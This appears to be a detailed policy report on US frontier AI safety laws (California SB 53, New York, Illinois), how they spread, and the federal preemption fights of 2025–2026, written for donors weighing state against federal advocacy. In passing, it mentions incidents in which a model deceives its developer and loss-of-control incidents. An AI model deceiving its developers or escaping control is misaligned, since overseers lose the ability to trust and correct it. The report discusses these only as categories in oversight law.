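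Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first official evidence should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general start publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

### One practice for the whole company

A state law can change what a company does in other states if making separate versions of its product would cost too much. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after California's car emission rules. Carmakers met those rules to keep selling in a large market, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards to match them. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, explains when the European Union has a similar influence. The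 market must be too valuable to leave, the regulator must be able to enforce strict rules, the people it protects must be unable to move easily out of its reach, and the company must find it impractical or expensive to treat other places differently.

Frontier AI laws meet the last condition unusually well. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so it can't limit testing the model for bioweapons knowledge or securing its weights to California. People in any state can also read a framework posted on a public website. Rules about the finished product have less reach, because a company can switch on an age check or a chatbot warning only for users in one state.

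Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set "a de facto national compliance standard". Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) complain in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that bills in California and New York impose costs far beyond those states. They have a reason to exaggerate, since their constitutional argument against the bills depends on costs to other states, but they and the law firm agree that companies would not confine compliance to one state.

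The companies' own frameworks are weaker evidence of SB 53's reach than they first appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs in 2023 and 2024, before SB 53, and applied them company-wide. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety framework, so later versions can't be credited to SB 53 alone. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its voluntary policy alongside it. A company that keeps the two separate can meet the statute everywhere without making all of its promises enforceable.

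A better test will come in 2028, when Illinois starts requiring developers to be audited every year, which most have not committed to do. If each developer commissions a single company-wide audit and publishes the results, Illinois will have changed national practice by itself.

All three laws have limited reach over foreign developers. SB 53 doesn't exempt them, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. Wiener told Mission Local that many freely downloadable models come from overseas and that "we don't fully understand how these models behave".

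### Copying between states

There is much more evidence for copying. New York took most of its final text from California, and Illinois modeled its law on both. Nebraska's bill resembled them too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. But not every similar bill copies SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment article shows that Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced hers before Wiener had finished his.

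Efforts to copy the first law in other states have succeeded only where Democrats control the government, although LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. White House pressure helped stop or shrink the bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. Encode and the Secure AI Project worked on bills in several states, so a donor should count the cost of lobbying for each new law and not assume that later laws will follow from the first for free.

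The later laws in New York and Illinois may add little reach. If SB 53 already affects 80 percent of relevant development, a figure chosen only for illustration, they can together add at most 20 percentage points. They are useful mainly because they include stronger terms, such as Illinois's audits, and because two other attorneys general can still act if California repeals its law or stops enforcing it. A federal law that overrides all the state laws would remove that backup.

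Copying also spreads mistakes, such as the narrow definition of a critical safety incident that all three laws share. In New York, the text of California's SB 53 replaced a stronger bill. Hochul might have vetoed that bill if she'd had no milder model to offer, so it's unclear whether New York would have a stronger law or no law without SB 53.

### A template for Congress

SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal incident reporting standards that are at least as strict as the state's. New York's law has a similar provision, according to Davis Polk. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

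Policy researchers with different politics have treated the state laws as a starting point. The American Enterprise Institute usually favors light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right place to start regulating a technology that changes this fast. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. They also want California to improve its incident reporting and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

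Support from think tanks does not amount to a majority in Congress, which had enacted no frontier law modeled on California's by early December 2026. This path has produced the least so far but could achieve the most, since a federal version would cover every developer in the country. Members who borrow the text could also use it to justify overriding state laws. That might leave the country with a national law no stronger than SB 53 and bar states from adding audits as Illinois did.

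### Sponsors who seek higher office

Passing a state AI law gives a legislator a record to run on. Wiener and Alex Bores both ran for Congress in 2026 after passing theirs, and Bores lost his primary. Two candidates are too few to show whether writing an AI law helps a politician's career, particularly since his law also made Bores a target.

State sponsors can have influence beyond their states without moving to Congress. In September, Wiener, Bores and Illinois state representative Daniel Didech jointly called on AI companies to adopt an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Nothing indicates that the companies changed their conduct in response. When a sponsor does leave for Congress, the state legislature loses its specialist on AI.

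### Whether the laws changed much

Skeptics can argue that SB 53 mostly codified what the leading labs were already doing. According to the statute's findings, the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch", and a developer can satisfy the release requirements with the model documentation it already publishes. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have behaved the same way without the law, its strength is close to zero for those companies, and its wide reach adds little impact.

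But according to the same findings, not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. A legal duty also covers companies that are late or reluctant to report. Google, for example, first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. For a model above the compute threshold, SB 53 now requires the developer to publish the report no later than the model's release.

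A law should matter more if voluntary promises are weakening. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their commitments. SB 53 requires a company to have a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading the public about it, whereas without a statute the company could drop its framework whenever competition made it inconvenient.

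This protection is limited because the company can still rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the new version. A company could replace a promise to halt training at some danger level with a promise to consider halting, and still comply with the law. The law ensures that outsiders can see the weaker promise, but this helps only if customers, journalists or legislators then respond in ways that hurt the company.

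The objection is also weaker for duties that had no close voluntary equivalent. Labs did not previously make a routine of sending a state agency summaries of the risks from models they used internally, which are often more capable than any on the market, and they had no general legal duty to report AI safety incidents. The Hugging Face hack exposed the limits of the new reporting duty, but legislators can widen a definition more easily than they can create a reporting system. How much the 2025 campaign achieved therefore depends partly on what the sponsors can add in 2027.

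## How federal preemption can erase state laws

Congress could block those sponsors from passing anything new in 2027 and cancel what they have already passed. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and a bipartisan safety bill. None of these had overridden a state frontier AI law by early December 2026, although legislators in several states backed down before any court or act of Congress required it.

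### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Under express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airline prices, routes or services. When several state attorneys general tried to police how airlines advertised their fares, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the act stopped them.

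Courts infer field preemption when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left states no room to add rules, even ones that match federal law. Arizona made it a state crime for immigrants not to carry registration papers that federal law already required them to carry. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).

Conflict preemption applies when a state rule clashes with a federal one. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, but patients injured by a generic argued that state law required a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers because they could not obey both rules. Courts also find a conflict when a state law obstructs a federal purpose, which is a looser test.

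Field and conflict preemption pose little danger to SB 53 for now, because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that could occupy the field or conflict with it. The serious threat is a federal law that expressly preempts state AI laws. But Congress may not simply order state legislatures to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because valid preemption has to regulate private parties or give them rights. A bare moratorium on state AI laws is open to the same objection. Drafters could probably avoid it by giving companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. The Court reads the Airline Deregulation Act as giving airlines a similar right.

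Preemption suspends a state law but does not repeal it. The Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that when Congress repealed a national bankruptcy act in 1878, the state insolvency laws that the act had suspended came back into force without a new vote. If Congress preempted SB 53 for three years, the law would normally come back into force afterward, unless California had repealed it.

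### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents of state AI laws can also challenge them without an act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Courts can also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy object to the California and New York bills on this second ground.

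The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, even though California gets nearly all its pork from other states and nearly all the cost of compliance falls there. SB 53 is easier to defend, because many of the companies it regulates are in California and it gives them no advantage over rivals elsewhere. But the justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, so a well-funded company might still sue. The lawsuit would challenge the law's effect on how a company behaves in every state, which is what gives SB 53 its reach.

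### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House passed, by a single vote, a large budget bill that contained the first preemption clause. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congress offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterward that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there.

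Because the budget bill used reconciliation, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the clause to spending by making it a condition on new broadband money. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ban to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban, and Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause.

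Fewer senators oppose preemption than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the clause once it was clear he would lose. Republicans held 53 seats, and with the vice president's vote they could lose three of their own votes and still prevail, so the moratorium's opponents needed to win over only four Republicans.

### The defense bill

In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Republicans were circulating new preemption language. Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted it in the annual defense authorization.

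*Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025) reports that state officials of both parties objected within days. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because the sponsors offered no meaningful federal rules to replace the state ones. Senate Democrats could also have blocked the clause without Republican help.

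### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the defense bill attempt failed. The order could not void state laws, because the Supremacy Clause does not include executive orders among the kinds of law that override them. A president's orders need authority from the Constitution or Congress, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. No statute lets a president cancel state AI laws. A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

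The order therefore works indirectly, through lawsuits, money and agency proceedings. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what resulted from several of its provisions.

| Part of the order | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Challenge state AI laws in court | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, which the state replaced before any ruling |
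| Broadband funding | Deny leftover grant money to states with "onerous" AI laws | A source of pressure on legislators; no state is known to have lost money |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state AI rules | A proposed policy statement, issued for comment on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | No standard in force |
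| Legislative proposal | Recommend a preemption statute to Congress | The White House published a framework on 20 March; Congress has not enacted it |

The broadband condition applies to the grant money a state has left after paying to build networks. Congress created the grant program in 2021 to extend internet access, so a court might well question whether Congress authorized a condition about AI. Still, the threat of losing the money can influence a legislature long before a court considers whether the condition is lawful.

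The trade commission's proposal rests on conflict preemption. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and under the order's theory, a state contributes to deception if it forces a developer to alter a model's truthful output. The proposed statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

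EPIC campaigns against preemption, but precedent gives its position some support. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its drug labels overrode state lawsuits. Courts would decide for themselves whether Colorado's law conflicts with a federal one. The theory hardly applies to SB 53, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not change a model's output.

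### States that gave way without a ruling

The administration has had more success with state legislators than with Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Doug Fiefia's HB 286 had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent before the White House sent its memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the state Senate majority leader, and the bill then died in the Senate. The memo had no legal force, so Utah's Republican senators could still have passed the bill, and nothing in federal law would have stopped the state from enforcing it.

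Fiefia beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, which means he could reintroduce the bill in 2027 in the chamber where it died.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions did not discriminate. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department each sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The trade commission was still using the original act as its example seven weeks after the signing.

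Colorado had reasons beyond the lawsuits to rewrite its 2024 act. Polis had signed it with open reservations, and the legislature had already postponed it once, in August 2025. Since the state was already unsure of the law, rewriting it was an easy way to avoid an expensive case. California's sponsors show no similar doubts about SB 53, and their governor has little to lose by fighting Trump in court.

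### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the earlier attempts at preemption, it offered substantial federal duties in return.

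For three years, the draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office, the draft would not preempt laws of general applicability, common law remedies such as negligence suits, or laws on the use or deployment of AI.

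Trahan's office named some of the state provisions the draft would displace, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law and wants stronger federal rules, thinks a court would find that it displaces several more.

| State provision | Subject | Effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model safety | Displaced ("federalized", in the words of Trahan's office) |
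| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Displaced, according to Trahan's office |
| Part of California SB 942 | Watermarks in AI-made content | Displaced, according to Trahan's office |
| Parts of Texas's TRAIGA | Bans on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
| Colorado SB 189 | The 2026 replacement for the state's AI Act | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
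| Some California privacy regulations | Automated decisions about consumers | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Chatbots and children | Uncertain |

"Federalized" is a gentler word, but Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

The longer list depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains and that is narrower than the airline law's "related to". The federal law on commercial email displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject, so a court need only look at what a state statute covers on its face. Bullock expects courts to ask instead what a state law does in practice. His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat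 from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. On the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company can satisfy only by retraining its model regulates development, even if the text mentions only deployment.

California thus lost one pork case and won another. In *Harris* Congress had written an express clause, and in *Ross* it had not.

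A state could still argue that some of its rules fall outside the draft. For example, a duty to report an incident involving a model already on sale looks more like a rule about deployment than development. The sponsors evidently meant to cover such duties, since they named all three frontier laws, but a judge would start from the draft's text.

### What the draft offered in return

The draft's federal duties closely follow SB 53. They use the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines, and Bullock found some passages copied almost word for word. Large developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors within a year of enactment, and the auditors would report every six months. Illinois will require annual audits and has no licensing system. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, and let the Commerce Department set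 minimum standards for the frameworks.

Those standards would address a weakness in SB 53. According to Bullock, xAI complies with that law through a bare-bones document written in general terms. Bullock also argues that Illinois lacks the staff and rulemaking power to keep auditors honest when the companies they audit pay them. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad.

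The Future of Privacy Forum noted that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable, but that it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit headed by Public First's Brad Carson, had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson said the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

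### A narrower bill with no end date

The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not seem to protect laws already in force. The revision would leave alone general laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. Texas and Colorado would therefore lose much less than under the June draft.

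The three-year limit disappeared, however. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would be permanent and begin at once, while the federal market for auditors would take years to develop. Carson also warned that loose drafting might let companies use the clause against state patient and consumer safety laws.

In some respects the bill is stronger than the laws it would replace. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has claimed. Its definition of a critical incident includes loss of control even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified. The hack became public the week the sponsors introduced the bill, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act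 to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office.

The federal bill would not cover exactly the same companies as SB 53. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in such spending would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the federal law. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would have to publish one only under the federal law.

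State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal duties. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, would let them sue the largest developers for violating the rules on outside assessments, but not while the US attorney general had a case pending over the same violation. If the federal case came second, the state's case would have to wait. A US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore hold up state suits by filing a weak case and doing little to advance it.

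On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of another rewrite, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The rewrite would adopt "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be displaced. In less than six months, the proposal had changed from a broad three-year freeze to a narrow permanent one, and then to a version that might displace very little state law. The ads, the lawmakers' letter and the election results all put pressure on Trahan in the same direction, so it is hard to say which of them led to the changes.

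### After the midterms

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

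The annual defense bill gives the outgoing Republican majorities one more chance to preempt state AI laws, but by early December it was unclear whether they would try to attach preemption to it again. Any such clause would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to concede before January, when they would have a stronger bargaining position.

Republicans will also be unable to use reconciliation, since that requires a majority. Preemption could then pass only in a bill that most Democrats accept and that Trump, who can veto legislation until January 2029, will sign. Democrats would want strict requirements on companies in exchange, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of such requirements. A stalemate is therefore quite likely, and it would leave the state laws in force.

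Technology companies still want a national standard after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the trade association's argument for one. The history of other industries gives them some hope. The Carnegie Endowment found that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan, and that the best time to pass one is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. State frontier laws are not yet entrenched, since three states have them and the oldest has been in effect for less than a year. But the three laws are so similar that companies can hardly claim they impose conflicting requirements.

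### What California's email law left behind

In September 2003, California banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. Two weeks before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act. The federal act took effect on that date too, and California's consent rule never operated. Under the act, companies could send unsolicited commercial email to anyone until the recipient asked them to stop, and ordinary recipients had no right to sue.

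CAN-SPAM displaced state laws that expressly regulated commercial email, except where they prohibited "falsity or deception", so California kept a ban on forged sender information and misleading subject lines, with the same $1,000 penalty. In *Balsam v. Trancos* (2012), a state appeals court upheld an award of $7,000 over seven emails. In 2025, Washington's Supreme Court applied that state's surviving law to subject lines that misstated how long a sale would last. The exception is narrow, though. In 2006, a federal appeals court threw out Oklahoma-law claims over errors too minor to deceive anyone.

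An AI preemption law could likewise leave states with some power. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's general consumer law already prohibits deceptive business practices. If Congress preempted SB 53 but not general laws, the state could still sue a company that lied to customers about its safety testing. But it could no longer require the company to publish anything, so the company could avoid liability by saying nothing.

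### What Vermont's food label left behind

Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect on 1 July 2016. A federal judge had refused to block it the year before. The state has fewer than 650,000 people, but General Mills, Campbell Soup and other large manufacturers decided to label their products nationwide because making separate packages for Vermont was impractical.

President Obama signed a federal replacement on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The federal law ended state labeling requirements immediately, let companies use a scannable code instead of words, and set no fines for companies that ignored it. The Department of Agriculture then took years to write the rules, and labeling did not become mandatory until January 2022. For almost five and a half years, neither Vermont nor the federal government required a label. ARI describes the same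 kind of gap in its complaint about the FRONTIER Act.

Still, Vermont's law had lasting effects, even though it was in force for only four weeks. Without it, Congress might never have required disclosure, since the House had passed a bill in 2015 that would have preempted state labels and made federal ones voluntary. Some companies kept their printed labels. The law also let the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compare Vermonters with other Americans before and after the labels appeared. In *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), they estimated that opposition to genetically engineered food fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Many in the industry had feared that labels would increase opposition.

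AI developers would probably behave much as the food companies did. They have already written their safety frameworks and trained staff to follow them, so they would have little reason to scrap them right after preemption. But each company could weaken its framework without the public disclosure that SB 53 requires, and companies that had complied reluctantly would do so first.

### Four factors that set survival

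The two precedents and the recent proposals differ in which state rules they displace, how long they displace them, what exceptions they allow, and what they replace those rules with.

| Federal measure | State rules displaced | Duration | Main exceptions | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM, 2003 | Laws on commercial email | Permanent | Falsity and deception; general laws | Weaker, at once |
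| Food labeling law, 2016 | Labels for modified food | Permanent | Few | Weaker, mandatory after five and a half years |
| AI moratorium, 2025 (failed) | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years, later five | Laws that ease AI's use; general laws | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Deployment and use; general laws | Similar to state laws, with stronger audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Permanent | Minors; deployers and users; general laws | Similar, with power to suspend models |
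| Trahan's November summary | Laws weaker than the federal one | Permanent | More protective state laws | A federal floor |

Strictly, a law's survival depends only on how long it stays in force. A donor who cares more about the protection than about which government supplies it can count a federal replacement as partial survival. Suppose Congress preempts a state law with probability *p*, for *d* of the *T* years that matter. Suppose also that preemption removes a share *s* of the law's effect after exceptions, and that federal rules restore a share *f* of what it removes. The expected share of the law's effect that remains is

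1 − *p* × (*d* ÷ *T*) × *s* × (1 − *f*).

This example assumes a ten-year period and certain, immediate preemption of all of SB 53. The ten-year moratorium, with no replacement, would leave none of the law's effect. If federal rules restored half of that effect, the three-year draft would leave a share of 0.85 and a permanent version 0.5. A true floor would leave 1, because *s* would be zero for any law stronger than the federal one. If the permanent version had only a 20 percent chance of passing, the expected share would be 0.9.

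The time limit matters much less to someone who expects the most dangerous decisions about AI within three years. With *T* = 3, the three-year draft leaves 0.5, the same as permanent preemption. A delay in the federal rules also has a larger effect over a short period. If the rules took two of the three years to start working, they would restore only a third as much, and the result would fall to about 0.17.

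If the federal rules that replaced SB 53 were stronger and agencies enforced them, *f* would exceed 1 and preemption would improve on the state law. That depends on the administration, which could fail to write audit rules, just as the Department of Agriculture left food companies without a standard for years.

Even when a federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide which state rules are "more protective" and therefore survive. A 72-hour state deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day federal one, but it is harder to compare an annual audit by any qualified firm with continuous assessment by a licensed one. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal baseline that leaves states free to go further. But the act gives states less freedom over new cars, since only California may write its own rules and it needs a federal waiver. In June 2025, Trump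 signed congressional resolutions revoking several of those waivers, so even a long-standing exception can disappear when control of the federal government changes.

The formula also counts only laws that already exist. Bullock thinks losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would be worse than losing SB 53, because models will be more dangerous by then and voters may accept rules that legislators would have rejected in 2026. After a three-year freeze, California could enforce SB 53 again, but its legislature would have lost three years in which it could have amended the law.

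## Dividing a budget between states and Washington

How much those lost years matter depends on which government is more likely to write good rules in the meantime. Advocates disagree about that, and each side can cite events from 2025 and 2026 that support its view.

### Congress first

Jason Green-Lowe argued for lobbying Congress in a spring 2025 appeal to donors on the Effective Altruism Forum. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied for mandatory audits of frontier models and had about a month of funding left. In his view, only Congress can reliably override the wishes of the largest companies and make decisions that last long enough to matter. A new president can cancel an executive order, and Washington can overrule a state, but Congress, he wrote, "very rarely repeals its own laws."

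He also doubted that states could resist the companies. He noted that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole Civil Division of California's Justice Department had $20 million.

The House passed its ten-year moratorium that same spring, so his warning about preemption was justified. But his group's record shows the drawback of his strategy. In less than two years, a staff averaging about six people held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted edits that would have strengthened their AI bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress and said the aim was to have a plan ready for when a disaster or public pressure forced members to act. He thought advocates had already missed one such chance in 2023, when AI leaders' warnings alarmed Congress and the safety movement had no bill to offer. The aim is sensible,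 but it requires funding the work every year for an opportunity that may come late or never.

### States first

Pat Garofalo takes the opposite view in *The Battle Over Big Tech Will Be Won Or Lost*, an issue of Boondoggle, his newsletter about corporations and state governments. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills touching on AI in 2025. Garofalo thinks states move faster partly because they have no filibuster. Most don't, but Nebraska requires 33 of its 49 senators to end debate. He expected federal efforts to keep failing until Congress was "embarrassed into catching up."

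A year later, three states have frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none, so the forecast has held up well. But Garofalo also warned that technology companies would write weak bills for friendly legislators to present as reform. The number of state laws is therefore a poor measure of what a states-first strategy achieves. His examples also include data centers, surveillance pricing and children's social media feeds. Any state can protect its own residents on those issues, but only a few states have much influence over how companies train frontier models.

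### State laws as something to trade

A third group values state laws partly for what advocates could get in exchange for them. Companies want a single national rulebook, and preemption usually needs votes from both parties in the Senate, so its supporters have to offer something. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, counted seven Democratic senators whose votes Republicans would need. He proposed that Congress preempt state laws only on subjects it regulates itself. A federal duty to publish safety frameworks, for example, would displace only state laws on that subject.

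Bullock thinks state and federal governments should divide the work gradually, as they did with older technologies. Cities regulated electric power first, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935. That pace is far too slow for anyone who expects the most dangerous decisions about AI to be made within a few years.

Some evidence suggests that state wins lead federal lawmakers to offer stronger safety rules in exchange for preemption. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 and expanded the bill's main new provision, independent audits. The moratorium a year earlier had offered no safety rules. The Illinois bill was not the only influence on the draft, because Trahan herself pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model.

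Others besides safety groups can make this trade. In June 2026, IAPP reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office was negotiating a package that would have paired preemption with children's online safety rules, age verification and protections against deepfakes. Under that deal, the companies could have won preemption without accepting any frontier safety rule.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht had predicted this kind of competition. He expected child safety groups and unions to gain influence as voters paid more attention to AI, and frontier safety to become a minor concern within the coalition. He therefore urged safety groups to accept some preemption in exchange for narrow, strong frontier rules before the midterms.

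### The fight over Trahan's draft

Much of the coalition that had defeated the moratorium opposed Trahan's draft two weeks before its release. On 21 May 2026, advocacy groups urged her to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws, in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026).

ARI then bought its ads in Rep. Trahan's district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes two of them, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", in which ARI asked her constituents to call her office. In its announcement, ARI stressed children's safety, civil rights and privacy, and did not mention catastrophic risk, the subject of the frontier laws.

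Trahan replied that her plan reshaped state power without removing it. States would still police discrimination, deception and consumer harm, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

In *The Flood*, Leicht argued that safety groups had dismissed the real gains in the draft's federal rules. He complained that ARI's ads ignored those gains, and that one ad ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children. In his reading, the groups had made two bets. They thought state laws and public concern would keep improving the terms on offer, and they had joined an alliance so broad that most of its members would never trade preemption for frontier safety. He called neither bet unreasonable, and conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass. His larger worry was that other legislators would see the ads and avoid proposing compromises.

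ARI's best reply is that advocates who had accepted the June draft's terms would have given up more state authority than they needed to. The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks after the draft, with much narrower preemption. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, quoted two critics of the draft who welcomed the change. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new version "meaningfully better", and Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Trahan's November summary went further and proposed only a federal floor.

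In 2025, ARI's president, Brad Carson, told its readers that there was "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework.

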